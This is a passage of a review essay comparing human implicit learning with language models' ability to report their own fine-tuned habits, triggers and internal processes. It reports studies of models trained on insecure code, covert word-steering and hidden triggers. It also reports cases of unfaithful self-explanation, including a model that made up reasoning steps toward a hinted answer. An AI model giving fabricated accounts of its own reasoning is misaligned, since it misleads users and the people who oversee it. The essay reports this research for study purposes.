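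Models trained to reason at length did not gain much on these problems. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8 percent on three sets of problems, and DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model built on the same base, averaged 26.5 percent when it answered directly. Two other reasoning models, o1-mini and QwQ-32B, scored 18.7 and 13.5 percent. The DeepSeek comparison suggests that long reasoning may waste computation here without making the answers worse.

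Work from 2026 is mostly about how much reasoning is best. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. Harder questions may cause both long reasoning and wrong answers, so this pattern alone does not show that extra reasoning lowers accuracy. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) provides better evidence from problems about what other people believe. Longer reasoning was associated with more failures, and limiting its length reduced them.

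The effect also varies with the kind of problem. *BrainBench* (2026) reports that extended thinking helped models work out what a speaker meant, but sometimes led them to abandon a correct first answer about simple physics. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) attributes such losses to limits on a model's attention, whereas earlier work by Wu and colleagues attributes them to errors that build up from step to step. Neither explanation involves a conflict between verbal and non-verbal knowledge, which is central to theories of the effect in humans. Social reasoning and physics puzzles are also very different from the letter strings and faces used in the human studies, so it remains uncertain whether current models would still lose accuracy on the tasks that most resemble those.

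### Harmful descriptions and wrong descriptions

A description can disturb a skill even when it is accurate. A soccer player who says that the inside of the foot touched the ball is reporting something simple and probably true, but still slows down. A cyclist's theory of balance may also be wrong without harming their cycling.

For people, the experiments on faces and golf support the claim that describing a skill can disrupt it, at least when the skill is hard to describe and the test comes soon afterwards. They provide little evidence about whether the descriptions are accurate, since performance can drop even when the description is right. Better evidence on accuracy comes from the learners who wrote instructions for others. Their instructions were incomplete but useful.

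There is evidence of both problems in models. The recited sonnets lowered accuracy without describing anything. Zheng and colleagues also found that models often stated the wrong rule and still gave the right answer. On one set of translation puzzles, models could both find the right rule and apply it on only 5.3 percent of questions, yet they answered 16.7 percent correctly after reasoning. The models also gave many of these correct answers when they answered directly, so they may have recognized the pattern in a way that their written reasoning did not capture. But these rules were about the examples in the prompt, and a model can get such rules wrong without misdescribing itself, so whether models explain their own answers accurately is a separate question.

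Asking about a skill without disturbing it is also easier with models than with golfers, because a question asked in a separate conversation does not change the model unless someone trains it on its answer.

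## Can language models state habits they were never told they have?

In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of a habit, with no description of it in the training data, and then asked them about themselves. The models could often say what they had learned to do. An earlier model, trained on a task much like Reber's letter strings, could not say what it had learned.

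### Gambling, insecure code and a secret word

Betley and colleagues trained models to have several habits. Some models learned to take the riskier of two lotteries, and some to write code with security flaws. Others learned to play Make Me Say, a game in which one player tries to get an unsuspecting partner to say a particular word, such as "ring", without saying it first or revealing the aim. The training data contained only the choices, the code or the conversations.

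*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of this result. A model trained to gamble was asked "How would you describe your predisposition when deciding between two lotteries?" and answered "Risk-seeking". Models trained to choose cautiously reported the opposite tendency, so fine-tuning on lotteries does not by itself make a model describe itself as risk-seeking.

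Bozoukov and colleagues repeated all three tasks with open models and measured the share of answers that showed awareness of the habit. With adapters in every layer, the share was 100 percent for gambling, 82 percent for insecure code, and 72 and 68 percent for the secret words "ring" and "spring". With the smallest possible adapter in a single layer, the shares were 100, 85, 66 and 56 percent, in the same order.

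The tasks are hard to compare because some questions reveal more of the answer than others. "Do you write secure or insecure code?" has two possible answers. One question about the secret word lists ten words to choose from, and another includes the fact that the user has just said "Ring" and asks how the model feels. A much harder question asks for a movie title that contains the word.

Bozoukov and colleagues also took the vector that produced one habit and added it to a model while asking about the other habit. Only 10 to 22 percent of the answers then counted as self-aware, so an arbitrary disturbance does not produce these reports. The matching vector produces both the reports and the habit. Perhaps it pushes the model toward the idea of risk in everything, including its choices and its description of itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* instead treats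 the vector result as a sign of introspection, but whether such reports need privileged access is a separate question.

### Hidden triggers and the reversal curse

Some of Betley and colleagues' models had a habit that appeared only when the prompt contained a trigger, such as a particular phrase. These models could often recognize in multiple-choice questions that they had a trigger, but they did not state what it was when asked open-ended questions.

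Betley and colleagues suspected that the cause was the reversal curse, a flaw in how models store facts. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) had reported it after fine-tuning GPT-3 on invented statements such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", each in 30 different wordings. The model gave the right name 96.7 percent of the time when asked with the description, but the right description only 0.1 percent of the time when asked with the name. In a second set of facts, the training statements put the name first, and the model then failed to supply the name from the description. It gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

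The models could follow the logic, since a model like GPT-4 can easily reverse a statement that is in its prompt. They fail when they have to retrieve the statement from their weights, which seem to store a link from the first item to the second but none in the other direction.

A triggered habit has the same one-way structure. During training, the trigger comes before the behavior, but naming the trigger requires going from the behavior back to the trigger. A multiple-choice question that lists possible triggers avoids this problem because the model reads the trigger and only has to go from there to the behavior. Participants who had studied Reber's strings had a similar advantage when Perruchet and Pacteau showed them letter pairs to rate.

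If this explanation is right, training on reversed text should help. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both directions, keeping names intact, and the models became far better at reversed questions (*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, 2024). Betley and colleagues found that models could sometimes name their triggers after similar training. The failure to name them therefore seems to result from the order of text within the training examples, which has no obvious counterpart among the explanations for human implicit learning.

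### Working out a city from its distances

A model that reports its gambling habit is doing out-of-context reasoning, which means using facts or patterns that are spread across its training data and absent from the prompt. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups this result with earlier experiments by Treutlein and colleagues (2024) in *Connecting the Dots*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements giving the distance between known cities and an unnamed one, "City 50337". Each distance fits a whole circle of places, so no single statement identifies the city, but together the statements identify Paris.

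The models named the hidden city correctly 56 percent of the time on average, across five cities. They could also use the answer. When a multiple-choice question asked about local food, they gave the right dish a probability of 57 percent, even though the wrong options were dishes from neighboring countries. They did this without a chain of thought. When the researchers instead included up to 200 of the statements in the prompt, the models essentially failed.

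Treutlein and colleagues also trained models on the inputs and outputs of 19 arithmetic functions with meaningless names. The models could write correct definitions of most of the simple ones, and in a further experiment they correctly defined *x* + 883, which they had probably not seen often before. They had more trouble with functions that combined multiplication and addition. They could also work backward from an output to an input, although they had been trained only in the forward direction. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the reversal curse does not apply here because the models already knew how to invert simple functions, whereas nothing about Uriah Hawthorne could help a model work out what he composed. A trigger is similarly arbitrary, so a model could not work it out from the behavior it sets off.

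Other results were weaker. In one task, the model learned two unnamed functions, and each training example used one or the other. When asked in multiple choice which functions it had learned, it did better than chance but was usually wrong. In another task, models learned to predict biased coins. Their stated probabilities were often wrong, but models trained on a coin that landed heads 80 percent of the time gave more weight to that figure than models trained on a 70 percent coin. The researchers could tell 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models apart in this way, although a single answer from one of these models would have suggested that it didn't know its coin's bias.

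### Rules for strings of words

The language model experiment most similar to artificial grammar learning is older, and its results are less encouraging. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) had GPT-3 sort strings of five words or digits according to a hidden rule, such as "contains the word 'cat' and a digit". Each prompt showed 32 labeled strings and one new string to classify. After fine-tuning, the model was more than 90 percent accurate on ten kinds of rule.

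Sherburn and colleagues checked what the model had learned, which many of the human experiments did not do. They altered strings to separate the intended rule from similar ones, for example by changing "cat" to "gato" or "paris" to "parisian". They also accepted any stated rule that matched the model's behavior, even if it was not the intended one. These steps meet Shanks and St. John's requirement that an awareness test cover the information that produced the performance.

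The fine-tuned model was wrong all 200 times it was asked to state the rule in its own words. When it chose between the correct rule and a wrong one, it did better than chance for about half of the ten kinds of rule. Further training on correct explanations of the other rules helped a little, but its accuracy at stating the rule stayed at zero for seven kinds and exceeded 15 percent for only one. People similarly recognize more than they can put into words.

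The comparison with Betley and colleagues' models is imperfect because those models had a fixed habit in their weights. GPT-3 had learned a general skill of sorting by rules, but the particular rule was in the prompt and changed from one prompt to the next. GPT-3 also had no training in following instructions. GPT-4, without fine-tuning, stated the rule correctly 72 percent of the time for the three kinds of rule it handled best, compared with 7 percent for GPT-3. Sherburn and colleagues think instruction training explains part of that difference.

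Ma and Xu (2025), in *Implicit In-Context Learning*, gave newer models a task from research on human language learning. GPT-4o and o3-mini read paragraphs containing invented nouns, again supplied in the prompt, and then gave plurals for new nouns. Most of the nouns in the paragraphs formed the plural with "-ka". When five of the nine nouns were regular, o3-mini used "-ka" 76 percent of the time and correctly identified it as the regular ending in 10 of 15 runs. GPT-4o used it 42 percent of the time and never identified it. The model that could state the pattern also followed it more often, whereas Reber's participants performed well but could explain little of what they had learned.

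In September 2026, Agarwal's *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* put the habit in the weights by training a small Llama model to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. When asked which ingredients it would use for a dish, the untrained model avoided all five 4 percent of the time, while the trained models avoided them about 90 percent of the time. But when asked which ingredients they would avoid that a traditional chef would use, the trained models named on average fewer than 0.2 of the five, compared with 0.48 for the untrained model. Adding examples of correct self-description to the training data did not help.

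The models had apparently learned not to write certain words, no matter whose cooking they were describing. This is a simpler explanation than implicit knowledge, because they would need those words to list the ingredients they avoid. When asked what a professional chef would put in the traditional dish, the untrained model mentioned at least one of the five ingredients 93 percent of the time. After training, that fell to 36 percent with one training method and 14 percent with another.

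Agarwal argues that the model can still access the information, because its answers about particular dishes predicted its recipes with 87.8 percent accuracy. Always guessing the usual outcome for each ingredient would have scored 77.4 percent. But the model in that analysis left out garlic only 19 percent of the time, too rarely for a model that avoids all five ingredients in about 90 percent of dishes. The 87.8 percent figure is therefore weak evidence about what the trained models could report.

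### The same task for people and models

Research on everyday choices comes close to giving people and models the same test, which none of these experiments does. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made 100 choices between pairs of rental homes that differed on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. Afterwards, they rated how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers compared these ratings with weights inferred from the choices, and did the same for choices between movies.

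Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) created the language-model version of the experiment in *Self-Interpretability*, and Atkinson and colleagues later adapted it. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each character had random weights between −100 and 100 on five attributes, and the models never saw these weights.

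Suppose Macbeth compares condos on two attributes, each scored from 0 to 1, and gives size a weight of 60 and ceiling height a weight of −30. Condo A has size 0.8 and ceiling height 0.9, so its value is 60 × 0.8 − 30 × 0.9 = 21. Condo B has size 0.5 and ceiling height 0.1, so its value is 60 × 0.5 − 30 × 0.1 = 27. Macbeth chooses B, the smaller condo, because A's high ceilings count against it.

After training, the researchers estimate the weights from the model's new choices with a logistic regression:

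probability of choosing A = 1/(1 + *e*^−(*b*₁*d*₁ + *b*₂*d*₂))

Here *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the differences between A and B in size and ceiling height, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the estimated weights. If the model has learned Macbeth's preferences, *b*₁ will be positive, *b*₂ will be negative, and *b*₁ will be about twice as large in magnitude. In a separate conversation, the model states its weights. An answer of 50 and −25 would be faithful because the proportions are right, while 50 and 25 would have the wrong sign for ceiling height.

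The table gives the correlations between stated and inferred weights. A correlation over only two attributes would be meaningless because it could only be 1 or −1, so Plunkett and colleagues pooled all 500 weights. Morris and colleagues calculated a correlation over nine attributes for each person and averaged the results.

| | Origin of the preferences | Before training to report | After training to report |
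|---|---|---|---|
| People choosing homes (two studies) | Their own | 0.80 and 0.86 | not tested |
| People choosing movies | Their own | 0.57 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | Random, from fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Random, from fine-tuning | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | Already in the model | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Already in the model | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The human figures are high partly because about half of the people choosing homes used only one attribute, which is easy to report. Without such people, the three correlations fall to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Participants could also have inferred their weights from the choices they remembered making. To check this, Morris and colleagues paid other people to estimate a participant's weights from the participant's choices. These observers' correlations were lower than the participants' own by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for movies, so participants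 knew something that observers did not learn from the choices. Participants were worse at reporting how they had combined the attributes. Between 35 and 47 percent identified their whole method correctly, compared with 17 percent expected by chance.

The models could not have looked back at their choices, since each question came in a new conversation. Common sense does not explain their success with the random weights either. When the models stated weights for the same characters before fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01.

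But a model could reach a correlation of 0.54 without information about the precise weights. Weights spread evenly between −100 and 100 have a correlation of 0.87 with their signs. If a model had information only about whether a character liked or disliked each attribute, and was right about 81 percent of the time, it would score about 0.54. At 93 percent, it would score about 0.75. Plunkett and colleagues describe the reports as quantitative, but these correlations alone cannot show whether the model has information about the strength of each preference or only accurate information about its direction.

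Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to report by showing them the correct weights for half the characters, then tested them on the other half. Accuracy also improved for new characters whose preferences the researchers had not instilled, so the models had learned more than the answers for particular characters. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls untrained self-reports unreliable and trains an adapter to improve them. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers fine-tune many versions of one model and train a single adapter that makes each version answer questions about how its behavior has changed. They then attach the adapter to a version it was not trained on. *Introspection Adapters* leaves open whether this produces introspection in the strict sense.

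### Names, simplicity and text

Much of the contrast between models' success and the failure of Reber's participants comes from differences between the tasks. People report attribute weights at least as well as untrained models do, and GPT-3 did worse with word strings than people do with letter strings. Any explanation has to account for why some habits are easier to report than others, for both people and models.

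Models may be able to state a habit because it already has a common name, such as "risk-seeking" or "insecure". Reber's grammars have no such names. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) provide a test of this in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added an invented word to a small Gemma model and trained only the vector for that word, on examples such as flattering answers or very short ones. Then they asked the model what the word meant and put its description into a prompt in place of the word. Mathews and colleagues used a similar method when they had people follow instructions written by learners.

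On average, the new words moved the model 92 percent of the way from its normal behavior to the behavior in the examples, and its own descriptions moved it 83 percent of the way. For flattery, the description worked as well as the word. For overuse of "like", which has no everyday name, the word moved the model 103 percent of the way and the description only 32 percent. An everyday name therefore seems to help a model describe what it has learned, but it is neither sufficient nor necessary. GPT-3 could not state rules as simple as "contains the word 'lizard'", and models could define *x* + 883, which has no common name.

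Hewitt and colleagues also found that a description can work for a model even if it means nothing to a person. The model gave "lack" as one synonym for a word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking the model for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 43 sentences to 16. Anyone judging that report by the ordinary English meaning of "lack" would have called it a confabulation.

Simplicity may also affect whether models can report a habit. A single added vector can produce the gambling habit, and models had more trouble with complicated functions than with simple ones. But five banned ingredients are also simple, as were the rules that GPT-3 could not state, and models reported 500 random weights moderately well even though those are not simple. For people, what they actually learned also matters. Reber's grammar fits in a few lines, but the fragments that participants seem to pick up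 would make a long, untidy list.

The third possibility is that models learn from text. They have read countless descriptions of gamblers, many by gamblers themselves, so a push toward risky choices may also activate the words that go with them. A golfer's swing has no such built-in connection with language. This probably makes reports possible, but it does not guarantee them. Atkinson and colleagues trained open models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters on the attribute-weight task. All of them learned to choose well, with correlations of about 0.9 between their choices and the intended weights, but only the largest came to report the random weights with some accuracy. The small models had learned from text as well. (When in training the reports appear is a question for later.)

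Scale matters for ordinary grammar too. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compares models' grammatical knowledge, measured directly, with what they can express when asked in chat. In languages with the most training text, the difference shrank from 23 percentage points in small models to 4 in large ones. In languages with very little text, it was always small because the models barely knew the grammar. This is the nearest machine equivalent of the English speaker who knows that "a red big ball" is wrong, and the shrinking difference suggests that larger models can put more of such knowledge into words.

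*Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) finds a limit to how much of some concepts models can pass on through stated rules. These concepts may include ones that name social norms. The limit probably exists because the models never acquired the knowledge, an explanation in line with Harry Collins's view of tacit knowledge.

The form of the question explains several results that names, simplicity and text do not. The question "Risk or safety?" already includes the relevant dimension, and the attribute-weight task lists every attribute. GPT-3 did better when it could choose between two rules, models with triggers did better on multiple-choice questions, and people did better when they could rate letter pairs. The model had to produce the content unaided in only a few of the successes, such as naming Paris or defining a function.

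Even when asked a helpful question, models may be unable to report habits that no researcher deliberately instilled. When Blandfort and Pawar gave models only a description of the situation, the correlation between predicted and actual behavior was 0.04, and it rose only to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions. Plunkett and colleagues' models did better at reporting preferences they already had, with correlations of 0.46 and 0.40 before they were trained to report. But those preferences were guesses about what a character such as Jean Valjean would want in a cereal, and the same common sense could have shaped both the choices and the reports.

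## When do models misdescribe how they did something?

People who describe their habits accurately can still be wrong about what caused a particular choice. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that such errors are common, and that people rarely notice them because their explanations sound reasonable. At least one language model makes a similar mistake when it explains how it did arithmetic. It is harder to establish whether models can ever observe their own workings, partly because researchers disagree about what would count as observing them.

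### Stockings, detergent and swapped photographs

In one of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but 40 percent of shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12 percent the one on the far left. When asked for their reasons, they mentioned qualities such as the knit, and nobody mentioned position. When the experimenters asked directly whether position could have influenced them, almost everyone denied it.

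In another experiment, students memorized pairs of words and then named products. Those who had learned "ocean–moon", for example, were more likely to name Tide as a detergent. Across several such pairs, the related words raised the share of target answers from about 10 to 20 percent. The students tended to give other explanations for their answers, such as that their mothers used Tide.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer the cause of a choice instead of observing it. They infer it from a theory about what makes people choose things, usually one that everyone around them shares. If so, an outsider should be able to give the same explanation. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having people judge a job applicant from a file and then rate how much each fact about her had influenced them. People who had not read the file estimated how much such facts would matter. The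 two groups agreed closely, but neither was right about the actual effects, except on judgments of the applicant's intelligence. Blandfort and Pawar's comparison between models follows the same logic.

Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005) found a more dramatic version, which they call choice blindness. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of face photographs and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the rejected photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than 26 percent of the swaps. In the other cases, they defended a choice they had not made, sometimes by citing a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings.

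Critics have objected mainly to how Nisbett and Wilson asked their questions. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out in 1978 that only someone comparing groups could see many of the causes. If 20 percent of students name a product after seeing a related word pair and 10 percent name it without seeing one, about half of those who named it after seeing the pair would have named it anyway. No student can know which half they are in, and "my mother uses it" may be a correct explanation for many of them. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can accurately report what they are attending to while they are doing a task. Nisbett and Wilson asked afterwards, often about things participants had never attended to.

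Choice blindness also depends on the questioning. When Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2013, an expert interviewer first helped some participants recall in detail how they had made the choice, and those participants detected 80 percent of the swaps. These objections limit how far the findings extend, but they don't explain why people answered so confidently when they could have said they didn't know.

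### How a model adds 36 and 59

Smith and Miller's objection does not apply when a researcher can observe the process behind a single answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an attempt to do this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The researchers asked it for 36 + 59 in one word, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it described the method children learn at school:

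1. Add the ones: 6 + 9 = 15. Write 5 and carry 1.
2. Add the tens and the carried 1: 3 + 5 + 1 = 9.
3. The answer is 95.

The researchers found two paths working in parallel inside the model. One estimated the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, and arrived at roughly 92. The other used only the last digits, and relied on what was in effect a memorized fact that a 6 and a 9 give a sum ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, so the model reached the answer without carrying a 1.

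The researchers also tested the last-digit path by altering it. The same component is active when the model completes certain citations, because the model has to add a journal's volume number to a year to predict the publication date. In one citation, they replaced the component for "6 plus 9" with the one for "9 plus 9", and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the component works as they think. But Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so it cannot rule out a carry somewhere else.

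The proposed explanation is close to Nisbett and Wilson's. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people had written, but it had to learn to add without them. Nothing in training forced its explanation to match the way it adds, and since the method it describes and the one it uses both give 95, a user would not notice the difference.

The model sometimes describes its work accurately. When it worked out the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched what the researchers found inside it. When it was asked for the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. If the prompt hinted at an answer, the model sometimes worked backward from that answer and made up steps that would lead to it.

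### Grammar judgments and self-prediction

A false explanation shows that the model did not base it on the process it actually used. A true explanation is harder to interpret because the model could have inferred it from general knowledge. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) addressed this problem in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* by comparing each model with very similar ones.

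They measured what 21 open models knew about grammar in two ways. The direct measure was the difference between the log probabilities that a model gave to two sentences:

preference = log *P*(sentence 1) − log *P*(sentence 2)

If a model is eight times as likely to write "a big red ball" as "a red big ball", one measure of its preference is log 8, or about 2.1. The other measure came from asking the model which sentence was better English and comparing the probabilities of its two possible answers. If a model can consult its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match those of a nearly identical model, such as a copy trained from a different random starting point.

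The models did well on both measures, but the measures correlated only weakly, never above 0.25. A model's answers also matched its own probabilities no better than the similarity between models would predict. The same was true in a second experiment, in which models chose between two possible next words.

A sentence can be improbable just because its words are rare, so a model's judgments about grammar need not match the probabilities it assigns. Song and colleagues reduced this problem by using pairs of sentences that differed very little. Their second experiment also came closer to asking about the model's own predictions, and some of its texts were random strings of words with no correct continuation. The results therefore suggest that these models answer questions about language using different knowledge from what they use to write it. An English speaker who notices that "a red big ball"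 is wrong seems to have better access to the knowledge they use to speak, although nobody can compare that speaker with a nearly identical one.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) reached a more positive conclusion in *Looking Inward*. They asked models to predict facts about their own answers, such as the second letter of the word they would use to complete "Near the summits of Mount". At first, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on tens of thousands of examples of its own behavior, and fine-tuned other models on the same examples for comparison. The table shows the models' prediction accuracy, in percent, on new kinds of tasks after this training.

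| | Predicting Llama 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5 | 36.6 |
| GPT-4o | 31.8 | 49.4 |

More training examples did not close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at about 35 percent. In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behavior by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions where its behavior had changed, it predicted the new behavior 35.4 percent of the time and the old behavior 21.7 percent, although nobody had trained it to describe the change.

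They suspect that the models simulate themselves, internally completing the phrase with "Fuji" and then reading off the "u". This would explain why the models could not predict anything that depends on a long answer, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. An earlier version of the paper, *Looking Inward* (2024), also reports that models had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy, which fits Blandfort and Pawar's results.

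The two studies are compatible if models need training to predict themselves, because Song and colleagues tested models without that training. They also criticize the other study's choice of comparison models. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so each may predict the other poorly for reasons unrelated to introspection. A fairer comparison would use a nearly identical model trained on the same examples.

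### Three tests for introspection

Part of the dispute is about definitions. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, require only that an introspective self-report be accurate and that the state it describes help cause it. In one of their two examples from Google's Gemini models, the model wrote a poem about elephants and then said that its creative process included reading the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done. They treat this description as an imitation of human writers.

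Comșa and Shanahan's other example concerns temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each word. A model cannot look this setting up, but when they asked Gemini to write a sentence about elephants and then judge its own temperature, it correctly inferred a low setting from a plain factual sentence and a high one from a sentence about hordes stampeding for love. They count this as introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the report.

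*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) argues that this definition is too generous. Someone who reads a thermometer can correctly report their own fever, but anyone else could read the same thermometer. The paper requires privileged access, which it defines as getting information about oneself more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less. Its experiments support the worry about sampling temperature. Models asked for a "crazy" sentence nearly always reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting, and they judged their own temperature no better than other models did.

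This definition, read strictly, could also exclude self-simulation. Anyone who can run Llama can give it the phrase about the mountain and read the second letter of its answer, probably with no more computation. But Song and colleagues cite the self-prediction results as evidence of privileged access, so it is not obvious how they would apply the cost condition.

Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett raise a different problem in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (2025). Researchers usually test a self-report by changing something in the model and checking whether the report changes too. But the change may affect the report without going through the state that the report describes. For instance, training a model on gambles might give it a taste for risk and, separately, a stored belief that it is risk-seeking. If the taste for risk then disappeared, the model would go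 on reporting it. Similarly, someone who has read a popular psychology book may correctly say that they judge how common things are by how easily examples come to mind, without having noticed themselves doing it.

Privileged access and freedom from bypassing are separate requirements. A model's judgment of its temperature can depend on the real temperature even if anyone could make the same judgment. Its report of its taste for risk might instead come from a stored belief that is unavailable to outsiders but doesn't depend on the taste itself. Bypassing matters in practice because a stored belief may become false in a new situation without the model detecting the error. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) looks for ways to train models to avoid bypassing, but leaves open whether models have privileged access without fine-tuning.

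### Detecting an implanted concept

Morris and Plunkett knew of only one experiment that seemed to avoid bypassing, which Jack Lindsey of Anthropic published in October 2025. As *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes, Lindsey recorded a model's activations when it was asked to talk about a word such as "bread", and subtracted the average for other words. This gave a vector **v** for the concept, which Lindsey then added to the residual stream **h** during an unrelated conversation:

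**h**′ = **h** + α**v**

Here α sets the strength. The prompt explained that a researcher might inject thoughts into the model, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A bread vector could easily make a model say "bread". It is harder to see how it could make the model say that it detects an injected thought, unless the model registers the disturbance in some way. (Morris and Plunkett later added a note that even this part of the test might not be safe from bypassing.)

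At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly, in about 20 percent of trials. The commercial models gave no false alarms across 100 trials without an injection. The vectors also did not make the model say yes to unrelated questions. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model replied that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm.

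Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. The researcher inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply, where it made no sense, and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called it an accident, but it tended to accept the word as intentional if the researcher had also injected the bread vector earlier in the conversation. So the model seems to check its earlier activations when it decides whether a word was its own, and a researcher can fool it by altering them. Johansson's participants accepted most of the swaps without any such tampering, though an out-of-place word is easier to notice than a swap between two unfamiliar faces.

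Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the detection experiment with 821 concepts and two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injection when there was none. When there was one, Qwen reported it in up to 54 percent of its coherent replies and Llama in up to 32 percent, depending on the layer, but neither named the right concept more than 14 percent of the time.

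The wrong guesses had little to do with what the researchers had injected. "Apple" accounted for 75 percent of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21 percent of Llama's. Correct guesses also tended to come later in the reply than wrong ones. When the injection stopped before the reply began, Qwen detected it about as often, but mentioned the right concept much less when the injection was at the middle and later layers. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people. People in the letter-string experiments may be in a similar position when a string feels familiar and they have to explain why.

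Some of the apparent detection comes from a tendency to say yes. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at the better layers, under one injection setting, it said 29 percent of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It said yes more often when asked about its own injected thoughts, so the bias does not explain all of the apparent detection.

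Other replications give stronger evidence that models can detect an injection than that they can name it. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter model could detect an injection made earlier in the conversation, after the researchers had removed the vector. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced detection and naming to largely separate parts of the model. It also found that models detected far more injections when the researchers suppressed the models' tendency to refuse requests, so ordinary tests probably underestimate this ability.

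Researchers still dispute whether this is introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections but asks whether they represent their own states or merely react to an irregularity and report it afterwards. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that reacting to an irregularity can be introspection, provided the report depends on the internal change and doesn't just translate it directly into words. On either view, detecting an unusual disturbance is much less than knowing how one added two numbers.

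### What I tend to do and how I did it

A self-report can describe a disposition, meaning what someone tends to do, or a process, meaning how they arrived at a particular answer. In *Introspective Interpretability*, Belinda Li similarly distinguishes descriptions of a model's behavior from descriptions of its internal mechanisms.

People seem to report their dispositions more accurately than their methods. People choosing rental homes, for instance, were better at reporting how much each attribute mattered than how they had combined the attributes. Similarly, models are better at reporting a taste for gambling than at explaining how they add. One likely reason is that a disposition shows up in many choices or training examples, while a sum such as 95 contains no evidence of how it was calculated. A person or model asked to explain the sum will therefore probably describe the usual method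 of addition.

The evidence does not yet establish that models report their dispositions better than their methods. They often fail to report dispositions too, as the recipe-writing models did, and before training they could barely predict the second letter of their own answers. The successes and failures also come from different models and tasks. A better test would teach a model a habit it could carry out by either of two known methods, then ask it about both the habit and the method.

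Training may improve models' poor reports about their own processes. Li describes early experiments in which researchers trained models to explain their own internal computations, using the results of interpretability tests as the correct answers. Each model learned to explain its own computations better than other models learned to explain them, especially when there were few training examples. Ordinary training, by contrast, never corrects a model that says it carried the 1 when it actually added another way, because carrying the 1 is the method taught in textbooks.

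## How does implicit knowledge become statable in people?

French-speaking children choose correctly between the French words for "a" and "the" years before they can explain the choice. Karmiloff-Smith (1986), in *From meta-processes to conscious access*, proposed that explanation becomes possible because the child's mind re-encodes what it has already mastered, a process she called representational redescription. Some psychologists think instead that people gradually learn about their own mental states, and others that people work out the knowledge afresh after their performance surprises them. The three accounts differ on when a report should appear and what it is based on.

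### From "un mouchoir" to "un de mouchoir"

Karmiloff-Smith distinguishes four levels of knowledge:

1. At the implicit level, a procedure produces correct behavior but can run only as a whole, so nothing else in the mind can use one of its parts.
2. At the first explicit level, the mind has copied the procedure into a form with separate parts, losing some detail. It can now compare one procedure with another, but the person is not conscious of this.
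3. At the second explicit level, the knowledge is open to consciousness, though perhaps only as an image or a sense of movement.
4. At the third explicit level, the knowledge is in an abstract code shared by all the senses and by language, so the person can put it into words.

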